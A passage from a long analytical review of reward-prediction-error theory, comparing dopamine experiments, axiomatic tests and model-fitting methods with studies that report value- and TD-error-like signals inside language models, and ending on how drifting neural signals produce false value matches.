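Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon, said in The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests as Jeong and colleagues and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, in then-unpublished work. He thought the tests might have falsified "a model instance" but came nowhere near falsifying the whole class of prediction-error models. Uchida had made much the same point in reply to the 2022 paper.

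This argument is logically correct, because refuting a class of models means showing that none of them could produce the result, and testing a few simple ones can't show that. But by the same logic, a model that fits one experiment is evidence for that model, and it supports the rest of the class only to the extent that the other models share whatever made it fit.

Namboodiri accepted Paton's point but replied that no single version of the theory captures all the known results, and that animals can't use a different algorithm for each paper. This objection holds for some of the differences between versions but not all. A mouse running down a corridor sees landmarks that a mouse waiting for an odour doesn't, so its state representation should differ. There is less reason for the update rule or the discount rate to change, and a theory that lets them change should include a rule for when they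 do. For example, Qian's explanation needs discounting that is too steep to fit Jeong's result with the longer delay. The same standard applies to ANCCR, because its developers have since added an innate response to reward and suggested generalisation between odours.

### Predictions that divide the rivals

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt advised scientists to write down several rival hypotheses and then run an experiment in which every possible result would rule out at least one of them. The best dopamine experiments come close to this. The jumps in the teleport experiment, for instance, tested a family of value models at once, because the prediction held for any shape of value curve.

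A theory is harder to test when its defenders and critics disagree about what it predicts. In the eleven tests of ANCCR, Jeong and colleagues chose the TD models that represented the competing theory, and much of the later argument has been about that choice. A failed prediction would be stronger evidence against a theory if its defenders had made the prediction in advance.

The trials on which rival models make different predictions can also be very rare. One test of whether a mouse infers that two options have swapped places is how it responds when it earns a reward at one port, switches, and earns a reward at the other. A mouse that takes the first reward as a sign that the other port is empty should be more surprised by the second. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025), only 94 of 30,707 trials began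 such a sequence, too few for a useful test.

### Models fitted to choices and tested on dopamine

When no single trial decides between the models, researchers usually fit each one to all the data and compare scores. The best score shows only which model did best, and all of them may be wrong. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin therefore argued in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2017) that researchers should also simulate each model and reject it if it can't reproduce the behaviour they want to explain.

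Wilson and Collins, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (2019), recommend a further check called model recovery. Researchers generate artificial data from each candidate model, fit every candidate to each data set, and count how often the procedure picks the model that produced the data. If it picks the wrong one of two models half the time on artificial data, its choice between them on real data is very weak evidence for either.

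Behaviour alone is often not enough to tell competing models apart. Williams, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Testing models at the neural level*, point out that many models of people's preferences predict extremely similar choices, and recommend comparing the models on brain activity as well.

Qü's experiment, which Collins also worked on, combines these remedies. Five mice poked their noses into a central port and then chose a port on the left or right. One side gave water 75% of the time and the other never did. The sides swapped without warning each time a mouse had earned between 7 and 23 rewards. A sensor in the core of the nucleus accumbens measured dopamine.

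The researchers fitted eight models to the choices. In the standard model, the mouse keeps a value for each port and updates only the value of the port it just chose. Five models extend this one, for instance by letting the value of the unchosen port fade. The other two use Bayesian inference, in which the mouse estimates the probability that each port is currently the one that gives reward. In the hybrid Bayesian model, the mouse also uses prediction errors to learn the value of the rewarded port, while in the pure Bayesian model that value is fixed.

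Model recovery showed that choices in this task can distinguish the Bayesian models from the elaborate value-learning models, and can rule out the standard model. But they can't reliably distinguish between the two Bayesian models, or among several of the elaborate ones. The table gives each model's score relative to the standard model.

| Model | Fit to choices (lower is better) | Fit to dopamine (higher is better) |
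|---|---|---|
| Pure Bayesian | −537 | 119 |
| Hybrid Bayesian | −531 | 81 |
| Also updates the port not chosen, in the opposite direction | −362 | −19 |
| Value of the port not chosen fades | −646 | 19 |
| Learning rate follows the size of recent errors | −656 | 20 |
| Learning rate for bad outcomes varies with surprise | −678 | 23 |
| Running total of past choices and rewards that fades | −653 | Not tested |

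The score for choices is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly the model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The penalty accounts only for flexibility that comes from those parameters. If a modeller tries ten state representations by hand and keeps the best, the AIC adds no penalty for having tried the other nine.

In Qü and colleagues' study, the dopamine data favoured Bayesian models by a wide margin. Their abstract says the choices did too, but the scores support a weaker claim. Four of the elaborate value-learning models fitted the choices slightly better than the Bayesian models did, though with five mice the differences were not significant.

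The two models predict different errors when one reward follows another. Suppose the sides swap with a probability of 5% on each trial. Only the correct side gives water, so a Bayesian mouse knows after a single reward that it chose correctly. If it stays, it has a 95% chance of being right again and expects 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.71, so the next reward gives an error of 0.29. Earlier rewards make no difference. The standard model fitted the mice best with a learning rate of about 0.85 for good outcomes. Starting from a value of zero, its error at the next reward would be 0.15 after one reward, 0.02 after two and 0.003 after three. In the recordings, the dopamine response to a reward that followed another reward was much the same whatever had happened earlier, and it never faded to zero. This pattern is more convincing than the overall scores because it shows where the value-learning models go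 wrong.

The pure Bayesian model has the highest dopamine score, even though it doesn't learn from prediction errors. To compare it with the other models, Qü and colleagues calculated what they call a pseudo-error, the reward received minus the reward the model expected. Dopamine in this task therefore resembled a prediction error based on inference about the hidden situation, but the fit is not evidence that the mice learned from that error. The researchers acknowledge that the error played only a minimal role in predicting behaviour. The mice had also trained for about ten days before the recordings, so they may have already worked out the structure of the task. ANCCR was not among the eight models tested, so the comparison is not evidence against it.

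### A test for every prediction-error model at once

Economists have long faced a similar difficulty with utility, the satisfaction that people supposedly maximise when they choose. Nobody can measure it directly, so economists work out which patterns of choice would be impossible if people were maximising anything. *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) applied this method to dopamine.

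They consider a person or animal that receives a prize from a lottery with known odds. Let D(z, p) be the dopamine released when prize z comes from lottery p. If D is a prediction error, there must be some number for how good each prize is and some number for how good each lottery is. D must rise with the number for the prize and fall with the number for the lottery. It must also have the same level whenever the prize was certain, since then there is no error. As they explain in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, a companion paper from 2007, this requires three axioms to hold:

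1. If D(z, p) > D(w, p) for one lottery p, then D(z, q) > D(w, q) for any other lottery q that can yield both prizes. The prize that releases more dopamine must do so whichever lottery it comes from.
2. If D(z, p) > D(z, q) for one prize z, then D(w, p) > D(w, q) for any other prize w that both lotteries can yield. The lottery that leads to more dopamine must do so whichever prize comes out.
3. D(z, certain to get z) = D(w, certain to get w). All fully expected prizes must release the same amount.

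Four artificial signals show how the axioms work. In the table, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and each percentage is the chance of winning.

| Signal | Win at 25% | Loss at 25% | Win at 75% | Loss at 75% | Certain win | Certain loss | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Surprise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
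| Reward received | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Value before the outcome | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The test does not assume a learning rule, a state representation, or that dopamine is proportional to the error. If a signal violates an axiom, it cannot be a prediction error about these prizes under any choice of values. In that case, Caplin and Dean call the theory "fundamentally wrong, not merely misspecified". With only two possible prizes, any signal that satisfies all three axioms can be written as a prediction error. With more prizes, this is guaranteed only if the signal also meets conditions on how smoothly it varies.

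#### What the axioms have shown

Caplin and Dean worked with Robb Rutledge and Paul Glimcher to test the axioms on people. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which participants won or lost $5 in lotteries with five different odds. The researchers pooled the data from 12 participants and treated them as if they came from one person. Activity in the nucleus accumbens satisfied the axioms. The team's journal article, *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010), reports that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied them. Activity in the anterior insula, a region folded deep in the side of the brain, did not, and may instead reflect how much an outcome stands out.

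Brain imaging measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, and averages over huge numbers of cells. Caplin notes that the result from the nucleus accumbens may blend two signals with different timing and size. Such a blend could satisfy the axioms even if neither signal was a prediction error. In the table above, subtracting "value before the outcome" from "reward received" gives exactly the prediction error, although each breaks axiom 3 on its own.

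Hart measured dopamine itself, with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of four rats. The rich lever gave four pellets 75% of the time and one pellet otherwise, an average of 3.25. The poor lever had the odds reversed, for an average of 1.75. The prediction error is the number of pellets received minus the lever's average, so four pellets give an error of 0.75 on the rich lever and 2.25 on the poor one, and one pellet gives −2.25 and −0.75.

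Six electrodes gave 12 comparisons for each of axioms 1 and 2. Four pellets released more dopamine than one in all 12 comparisons for axiom 1, and the poor lever led to more dopamine than the rich one in 10 of the 12 for axiom 2. When each lever always gave the same number of pellets, four pellets released more dopamine than one at four electrodes and less at two, which is consistent with axiom 3. But the calculated prediction errors explained only about 19% of the variation in dopamine. So a signal can rise and fall in the order expected of a prediction error even when a numerical model of that error fits it fairly poorly.

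The axioms are easier to pass than they look, for two reasons. Axioms 1 and 2 are conditional, so a signal that never varies can't break them. Hart dealt with this by requiring real differences in a consistent direction. Axiom 3 requires two responses to be equal, and a small experiment can easily miss a difference between them. Hart's result for Axiom 3 is weak because it comes from six electrodes.

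The result also depended on timing. Hart had chosen a window of about a second, centred two seconds after the reward, because unexpected pellets usually caused the largest response then. Hart later tried 118 windows, and only those centred at 2.0 or 2.1 seconds gave at least ten consistent comparisons for both axioms. Searching for a signal that passes is riskier still, because a wide enough search will find some that pass by luck. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* reports a search through recordings of the brain's magnetic fields for a signal with the right pattern. The search found one that peaked 320 milliseconds after the outcome and met the axioms reasonably well, but that signal needs a second test on new data.

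Tests of the axioms have also given negative results outside the brain. Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) used the axioms in *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* because different learning models can produce highly correlated error estimates. In one experiment, 29 people saw cues that were followed by an electric shock 20, 50 or 80% of the time. Sweating, pupil size, heart rhythm and breathing all responded to the shock, but the researchers found no sign that these responses rose or fell steadily with its probability, as a prediction error or a surprise signal would. Data from 264 people in eight earlier studies supported neither interpretation.

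#### What a pass leaves open

A signal that satisfies the axioms puts errors in the right order, but the axioms don't constrain the distances between them. Twice as much dopamine doesn't have to mean twice as large an error, because any rescaling that keeps the order also satisfies the axioms. Caplin also asks whether the numbers recovered this way are "beliefs" and "rewards" in the ordinary sense, or just numbers that make the formula work.

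The basic axioms cover only the moment when the outcome of a lottery with known odds appears, which is a bigger gap for the dopamine dispute. They don't constrain how dopamine responds to the cue, changes with learning or behaves during a delay. Rescorla–Wagner and TD models both satisfy the axioms, so testing the axioms can't distinguish the two. The axioms do bear on one of Uchida's objections to ANCCR, based on the finding that dopamine dips further when a more probable reward fails to come. That finding is a case of axiom 2, and any successful theory has to reproduce it.

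### Networks that researchers can inspect completely

Seeing more of the brain might not solve this problem. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment as often as they like. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that even this full access usually doesn't lead to a single explanation.

Researchers trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either. The researchers wanted to know which gates the network used, and where. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every possible circuit,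 meaning any part of the network that still connects input to output.

One strategy in this field is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for logic gates whose outputs matched the neurons' activity, and they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

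The other strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. Researchers change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and check whether both give the same output. When the team tried two algorithms for XOR, 159 ways of matching their steps to groups of neurons passed this intervention test perfectly. These included matches for both algorithms, so a perfect score didn't show which one the network was running.

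A network with spare capacity may really contain several routes to the same answer, in which case finding many circuits tells us something true about the network. The competing interpretations of a single circuit are more troubling, because they assign different functions to the same neurons with the same activity. XOR is also an extreme case. It has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so there are few chances to find out that an interpretation is wrong.

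As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once significantly reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, but adding more gates brought no further significant reduction.

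Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers accept that the problem may be different at that scale. They argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

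An engineer who only wants to predict or control what a network does can use any explanation that works, even if it is wrong, and Méloux and colleagues take that position seriously. But an explanation that works is not enough to show that a neuron computes value. Two explanations can agree on every input researchers have tried and still disagree about what will happen when the size of the reward changes, so a test supports one of them only if the other would have failed it.

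## What value signals have been reported in trained models?

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) makes the claim that most resembles the dopamine story. It reports two kinds of neuron in language models: "value neurons", which predict whether the model will get an answer right, and "dopamine neurons", which follow the TD error from one reasoning step to the next. A neuron here is one coordinate of the hidden state, and the biological names are meant only as analogies for what these coordinates seem to compute.

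Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had already predicted success from hidden states in 2022. In 2025, Cencerrado and colleagues showed that a linear probe could predict from the question alone whether a model's answer would be right. Their probe used the whole hidden state, while the new claim is that a tiny part of it is enough.

### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues use a two-layer probe to estimate value from a hidden state. They train the probe by TD learning, so the TD rule comes from the researchers' method. Such a probe could learn to estimate value from any hidden states that contain relevant information, even if the model never computed value.

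To find the coordinates that matter, the researchers add up the sizes of the probe's weights on each coordinate and discard those with the smallest totals. The probe predicts success about as well with fewer than 1% of the coordinates, which is about 35 of the 3,584 in each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B.

This shows that a few coordinates are sufficient, but the discarded ones may contain the same information. Sparse predictive coordinates also aren't unique to reward, since Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small subset of neurons predicts when a model will make things up.

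The table compares the value neurons with simpler predictors on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The score (AUC) is the chance that a method ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Test and model | Value neurons | Linear probe on all coordinates | Confidence the model states | Question length |
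|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| MATH500, Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MATH500, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| ARC, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ARC, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| ARC, Gemma-3-4B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ARC, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
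| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Value neurons have the best average, but it is only 0.05 higher than that of question length. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better on both tests. The scoring also favored value neurons, because it used their best result across several pruning levels, while question length had only one result.

Some of the baselines were weaker than they needed to be. For example, Phi's stated confidence scored 0.29 on ARC because Phi tended to state more confidence on the questions it got wrong. Reversing the confidence ranking would raise the score to 0.71, well above the value neurons' 0.63. A trained probe learns whether high inputs predict right or wrong answers, but the researchers assumed that higher stated confidence predicted right ones.

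The linear probe's worse performance is also odd, because its input included every coordinate that the value neurons include. It had thousands of coordinates and was trained on at most a few hundred questions, so it may have overfitted, or being linear may have limited it. Either way, its low score is weak evidence that value is concentrated in a few places.

These scores come from layers 2 to 4 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, before the model has done much with the question. I expect a real estimate of success to need some work on the problem, so these scores could rest mostly on the question's length, wording or topic. Predictions at the end of a finished answer are much better, with an AUC mostly above 0.8 on Minerva Math, another set of mathematics problems. But by then the hidden state can also reflect visible signs of trouble in the answer.

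The findings carry over from one set of problems to another. The coordinates Xu and colleagues picked out on different datasets overlapped more than they would by chance. A probe trained on MATH500 scored 0.69 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 0.66 for question length.

#### Value neurons before any reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to create the value neurons. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. When they kept the top 1% of coordinates in each model as value neurons, each trained model shared about 45% of the base model's value neurons, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

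There is a theoretical reason to expect some information about value in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose training rewards the model but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The best policy it could reach then satisfies

log π(trained) − log π(start) = (Q − V)/β

where π is the probability of writing a particular next step, V is the value before that step, Q is the value once the model has taken it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a step much more likely, the step must be better than the model's average.

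However, this argument gives only the difference Q − V, which isn't enough to recover V. It also doesn't apply to the base model, which had not been through this training. The overlap fits better with the idea that pretraining on text already gives a model information about which problems are hard. It could also arise because probes tend to pick the same conspicuous coordinates in related models.

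#### Switching them off

When Xu and colleagues ablated the top 1% of coordinates in one layer by setting them to zero, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%. Factual recall barely changed, so the model had not stopped working altogether.

But a mathematical answer can run to hundreds of tokens, while a factual one may need only a few, so the same small fault has many more chances to spoil a mathematical answer. The value neurons also overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. Language models often have a few such coordinates, which can be essential for reasons unrelated to reward.

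Xu and colleagues first published their paper on this experiment in February 2026 and revised it in May and November. In the November version, they added the factual-recall test, controls for large activations and a comparison of thresholds for the TD error. They also became more cautious in interpreting the ablations, describing what the neurons "might be" doing.

The limitations section in the May version covered only tasks without a clear reward and models with more than 32 billion parameters. The November version adds that the ablations offer "preliminary insights", and that large activations and the stability of the probes across repeated answers remain possible confounds. The abstract still uses the phrase "causal evidence". The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't give its results.

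### Dopamine neurons

To identify dopamine neurons, the researchers needed a TD error to compare them with. They divided each answer into paragraphs, had the model complete the answer repeatedly from each paragraph boundary, and used the share of correct completions as the value there. If 3 in 10 completions are correct when starting before a paragraph and 9 in 10 when starting after it, the TD error for that paragraph is 0.6.

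Researchers can rerun a model from the middle of a task and get the value from what it goes on to do, so they don't have to guess the shape of a value curve. This is an improvement on the dopamine experiments, in which nobody can rerun an animal from the middle of a trial.

The estimates are noisy, though. With 10 finishes from each point and a true value of 0.5 throughout, the calculated error would typically be off by about 0.22. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only the steps where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction.

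They later tried other thresholds on Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, one of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over all layers, the rank correlation with the TD error was 0.15 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.27 at 0.2, 0.28 at 0.3 and 0.19 at 0.4. Their original threshold of 0.3 gave the highest correlation, but only by 0.01, and 0.28 is still weak. If noise in the small errors were the only problem, the correlation should have kept rising at 0.4, unless too few steps were left to train on.

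A rank correlation is also weak evidence about whether a signal reflects the size of the error. If half the remaining errors are positive and half negative, a signal with only two levels, one for good steps and one for bad, would have a rank correlation of about 0.87. The observed figures are far below that, so they show at most a rough sorting of good steps from bad.

The researchers' best-known example is coordinate 1,517 in layer 5 of a Qwen model. It was among the top 50 in its layer on both MATH500 and Minerva Math. In one answer that began with little chance of success, the coordinate peaked when the model reached a key conclusion. In another that started well, the coordinate dipped when the model made a mistake a few hundred tokens in.

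These traces look much like the classic dopamine recordings, but they are chosen examples. The researchers also rescaled each coordinate using its average and spread over the whole answer. The height of a peak therefore depends partly on text the model had not yet written, so it can't be exactly the signal the model had at that moment.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of neuron are connected. When they set the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers to zero, the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1,517 moved. Zeroing a random 20% left them much the same. This is limited evidence of a connection, because removing a far smaller share of value neurons already ruins the model's mathematics, and any coordinate that depends on the reasoning might change after that much damage.

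#### Choosing the next step

The dopamine neurons can be used to improve the model's answers. At the end of each paragraph, the researchers had the model write four possible continuations, scored them with a probe on the dopamine neurons, and kept the best. On part of MATH500, this raised accuracy to 77.8%, from 72.2% when the model wrote its most likely answer. Another method, which scores each continuation by how much more likely reinforcement learning had made it, reached 75.0%. The probe's 2.8-point lead over that method amounts to at most 14 problems, since MATH500 has only 500. On GSM8K, the probe trained on MATH500 reached 94.4% and the other method 92.8%.

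This is evidence that the probe can identify promising steps, but not that it reads a prediction error. All four continuations start from the same state, so subtracting V(present state) from each can't change their order. A probe that read only the value of the next state would select the same continuation.

### TD errors in games

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in a model that was clearly learning from reward. This was in-context learning, in which a language model learns from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The main model, Llama 3 70B, has 80 layers. For each task, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and looked for features that rose and fell with the errors of a simulated TD learner.

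#### The two-step game

In the first task, Llama chose left or right and reached a state called "apple" or "orange", which gave no points. It then chose left or right again and received points. Each of the four possible paths had a fixed reward. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run.

Llama often found the best path, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. Demircan and colleagues then fitted learning models to Llama's choices. Q-learning, a form of TD learning that keeps a value for each action in each state, scored 2,729 on a measure where lower is better. A "myopic" model based only on the immediate reward scored 2,864. The difference was statistically significant, and it matters because the first choice never earns points by itself.

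Neither model predicts Llama's choices very closely in absolute terms. If the score covers only the 4,600 free choices, assigning each option a 50% probability would score about 3,190, and the Q-learning model would give the action Llama took a typical probability of about 55%. Llama chose partly at random, so no model could have predicted every choice.

The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. It jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or paths mid-run, as an error should. When they switched it off, Llama earned fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off the least correlated feature in that layer did not have this effect on Llama's behaviour, though such a feature may hardly have been active anyway. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 also weakened the signals in later layers that resembled values and errors.

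The figure of 0.58 warrants caution for two reasons. It is the highest correlation in a search over all 80 layers, each with up to a few dozen active features. The "TD error" was also an average over the last four moves, and the researchers chose four because it gave a good fit to both the behaviour and the features. Hart's dopamine result was similarly sensitive to the choice of time window.

The recordings also come from the token just before each choice, rather than when the points appear. This feature is closer to a running record of how recent moves compared with expectations than to a dopamine neuron's burst as the juice arrives.

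Replications with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B produced similar correlations, although both models played the two-step game less well than Llama. This shows that the features are not unique to one model and suggests that a model can have a TD-like feature without benefiting much from it.

#### Predicting another agent

In the second task, Llama read the moves of a simulated Q-learner finding its way across a grid of 25 squares and had to predict the agent's next move. The agent lost a point for every move until it reached the goal, where it gained one. Llama's predictions improved as the text went on and were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just copying a pattern of moves.

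The features matched the agent's values and errors more closely than in the first game. When Demircan and colleagues switched off four features in different layers, each correlated at 0.75 or higher with the TD error, Llama's predictions became clearly worse. Switching off the same number of unrelated features made very little difference.

A reviewer suggested that Llama might only be looking up what had worked best before. In the original grid, a model that copied the moves of the best earlier episode made similar predictions. The researchers therefore built a grid of 49 squares and started each episode somewhere new. The look-up model fell to about chance while Llama still predicted well, which is good evidence that Llama wasn't relying on that particular shortcut.

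The result of another control is harder to explain in terms of value. Swapping the plus and minus signs of the rewards hurt Llama's predictions less than removing the rewards. If Llama had processed the numbers as value, the swapped signs should have made it predict that the agent would avoid the goal, and its predictions should have been worse than with no rewards. Part of what helped the predictions may have been simply that an unusual number marked the goal.

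#### TD errors without reward

The third task had no rewards at all. Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk between 15 points, arranged in three tightly connected groups of five, and predicted the next word. TD learning can still apply here if the learner predicts future visits instead of future reward. For each point it keeps an estimate, M, of how often the walk will visit every other point, with later visits counting for less. The error is

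δ = (1 for the present point, 0 for the others) + γM(next point) − M(present point)

The features had correlations of up to 0.62 with these estimates and 0.60 with their errors. A simple measure of surprise at the next word reached only 0.18. Switching off the best error feature, in layer 64, lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy is 25%, because every point has four neighbours. Guessing among all 15 words would give about 7%.

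These results show that Llama represents the wider layout of the groups, but they don't show that it learned the layout from TD errors. A learner that counted how often each word followed every other word could calculate the same long-range estimates from its counts. The correlation with the errors is also ambiguous, because at the start of a run, when every estimate is zero, the error for a point is 1 when the walk is at that point and 0 otherwise. A feature that only detected the word for that point would match this error.

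In Costa's experiments, dopamine in rats also responded to unexpected sounds when no food was involved. A language model feature that fits a TD error may likewise be unrelated to reward, because the same formula applies to anything a learner can predict.

### A maze with arbitrary rewards

Mathematics problems make reward hard to isolate because it always comes with correctness, confidence and the other features of a good answer. *How's it going?*, a summary of work at New York University with the philosopher David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes an attempt to separate reward from these features. The researchers trained language models in a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a punishment, and a third neither.

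Comparing the trained model's hidden states behind moves that led to the rewarded emoji with those behind other moves gave one direction in the hidden state. The same comparison for the punished emoji gave a second, nearly opposite direction. Swapping which emoji earned the reward reproduced the effects, so they didn't come from the emoji themselves.

Outside the maze, hidden states also leaned towards the "reward" direction when a model answered questions in mathematics and general knowledge correctly, and towards the "punishment" direction when it answered wrongly. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so the directions tracked more than confidence. Adding the directions to the hidden state changed how positive the model's writing was, how confident it sounded, and how often it backtracked or refused requests.

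All of these effects also appeared in models that had never been trained on the maze, including one trained only to predict text. As with the value neurons, reinforcement learning seems to have used something already present in the model.

*How's it going?* interprets the signal as "functional welfare", meaning how well or badly things are going for the system's goals, judged only by its behaviour. This is different from value. A test of value would check that the signal grows with the reward, but when asked whether the directions track the total reward of a run, the summary's author said this was still unknown. The neutral moves also don't quite fit a value interpretation. On a pure scale of value, they should lie on a line between the punished and rewarded moves, but the author describes the three groups as more of a triangle.

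### What would an error signal do with fixed weights?

The models' weights did not change during recording in any of these experiments, so an error signal inside them would have to serve some purpose other than updating the weights.

A model could use a prediction error to learn within the prompt. The text of earlier episodes stays in the prompt, and what the model computes at one token is available when it processes later ones. An error calculated after one episode can therefore influence the next choice, with the hidden states playing the role that weights play in training. Demircan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and others, in which simplified versions of these networks learned to use TD methods in this way when trained specifically on reinforcement-learning problems.

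Even here, a language model may not need prediction errors. TD learning suits a learner that keeps a running estimate and discards the experiences behind it, but a language model can consult the whole history at every choice. If an action has earned 6, 8 and 7 points, a language model can average them to get 7, while a TD learner that starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 would have an estimate of only 1.9.

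A player could do well in the two-step game just by remembering the reward from each path and picking the best, because each path always gives the same reward and the seven random episodes at the start cover about 3.5 of the four paths on average. The look-up model that Demircan and colleagues tested remembered only the best episode, so its poor fit doesn't rule out a better memory. They suggest that TD learning helps a model predict text by capturing events further ahead, which is possible, but a model could also capture those events by rereading.

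A prediction error is less useful to a model solving a mathematics problem. The model attempts the problem once, and the text doesn't indicate whether its final answer was right, so it has no reward to compare with its prediction. It could still use a judgement of whether a step went well, for instance to decide whether to continue or go back. Four kinds of step illustrate how this judgement differs from a TD error.

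| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | TD error | Was it a good step? | Kept at a threshold of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key insight in a hard problem | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Routine correct step in an easy problem | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Serious mistake in an easy problem | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | No | Yes |
| Another mistake in a lost cause | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | No | No |

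A routine correct step and a mistake in a lost cause can distinguish the two readings, because both have a TD error of zero but the first is judged good and the second bad. Xu and colleagues excluded these steps by keeping only large errors. In the remaining steps, the sign of the TD error matches the judgement, so a "dopamine neuron" could be responding to either the error or the judgement.

The simpler judgement would also be enough to explain the better choices among four continuations. It is close to what *How's it going?* proposes for the maze directions, which changed how often a model backtracked. A model that detects it has gone wrong can go back and try something else without having predicted its chance of success.

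## How often do value signals appear where there are none?

A search through thousands of neurons will always find some whose firing correlates with value by chance. Researchers use significance tests to limit these false matches to a known rate, usually 5%, but the standard tests are valid only if the observations are independent. Neurons' firing rates often drift, rising a little for twenty trials and then falling, and an animal's estimates of value also change gradually. When both drift, false matches can become very common.

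### Neurons that drift

By 2018, many laboratories had reported neurons in the striatum that represent action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as turning left. Between 12 and 40% of striatal neurons seemed to represent one, depending on the significance threshold. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) checked how often the standard test finds such neurons where there can't be any.

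A simulated learner chose repeatedly between two actions whose reward probabilities changed over four blocks of trials. The standard test compares a neuron's firing on each trial with the learner's estimated value for each action. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if its firing varies significantly with exactly one of the two estimates. Each neuron gets two tests at the 5% level, so slightly under 10% of neurons unrelated to value should pass by chance.

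The researchers first tried the test on simulated neurons that followed one of the values, with some noise. Then they tried it on neurons whose firing rate took a random walk, moving up or down by a small random amount on each trial. They also paired real recordings from other experiments with the simulated learner's values, which were unrelated to what the animals were doing.

| Neurons | Classified as action-value neurons |
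|---|---|
| Simulated to follow one action's value | 42% |
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey (89 neurons) | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of rats under anaesthetic (39 neurons) | 23% |
| Nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum of rats | 43% |

The test found as many value neurons among the random walks as among the real neurons. The auditory neurons were recorded from rats that were not awake and so could not have been making choices.

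### Why slow change looks like a match

Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated series of 1,000 points, and in each series the correlation between neighbouring points is 0.98. Both series change so slowly that they make only a few large swings in that time, and a few swings can easily line up by chance. If a and b are the correlations between neighbours in the two series, and these correlations fade steadily with distance, the number of independent points that would carry the same information is roughly

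effective number = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

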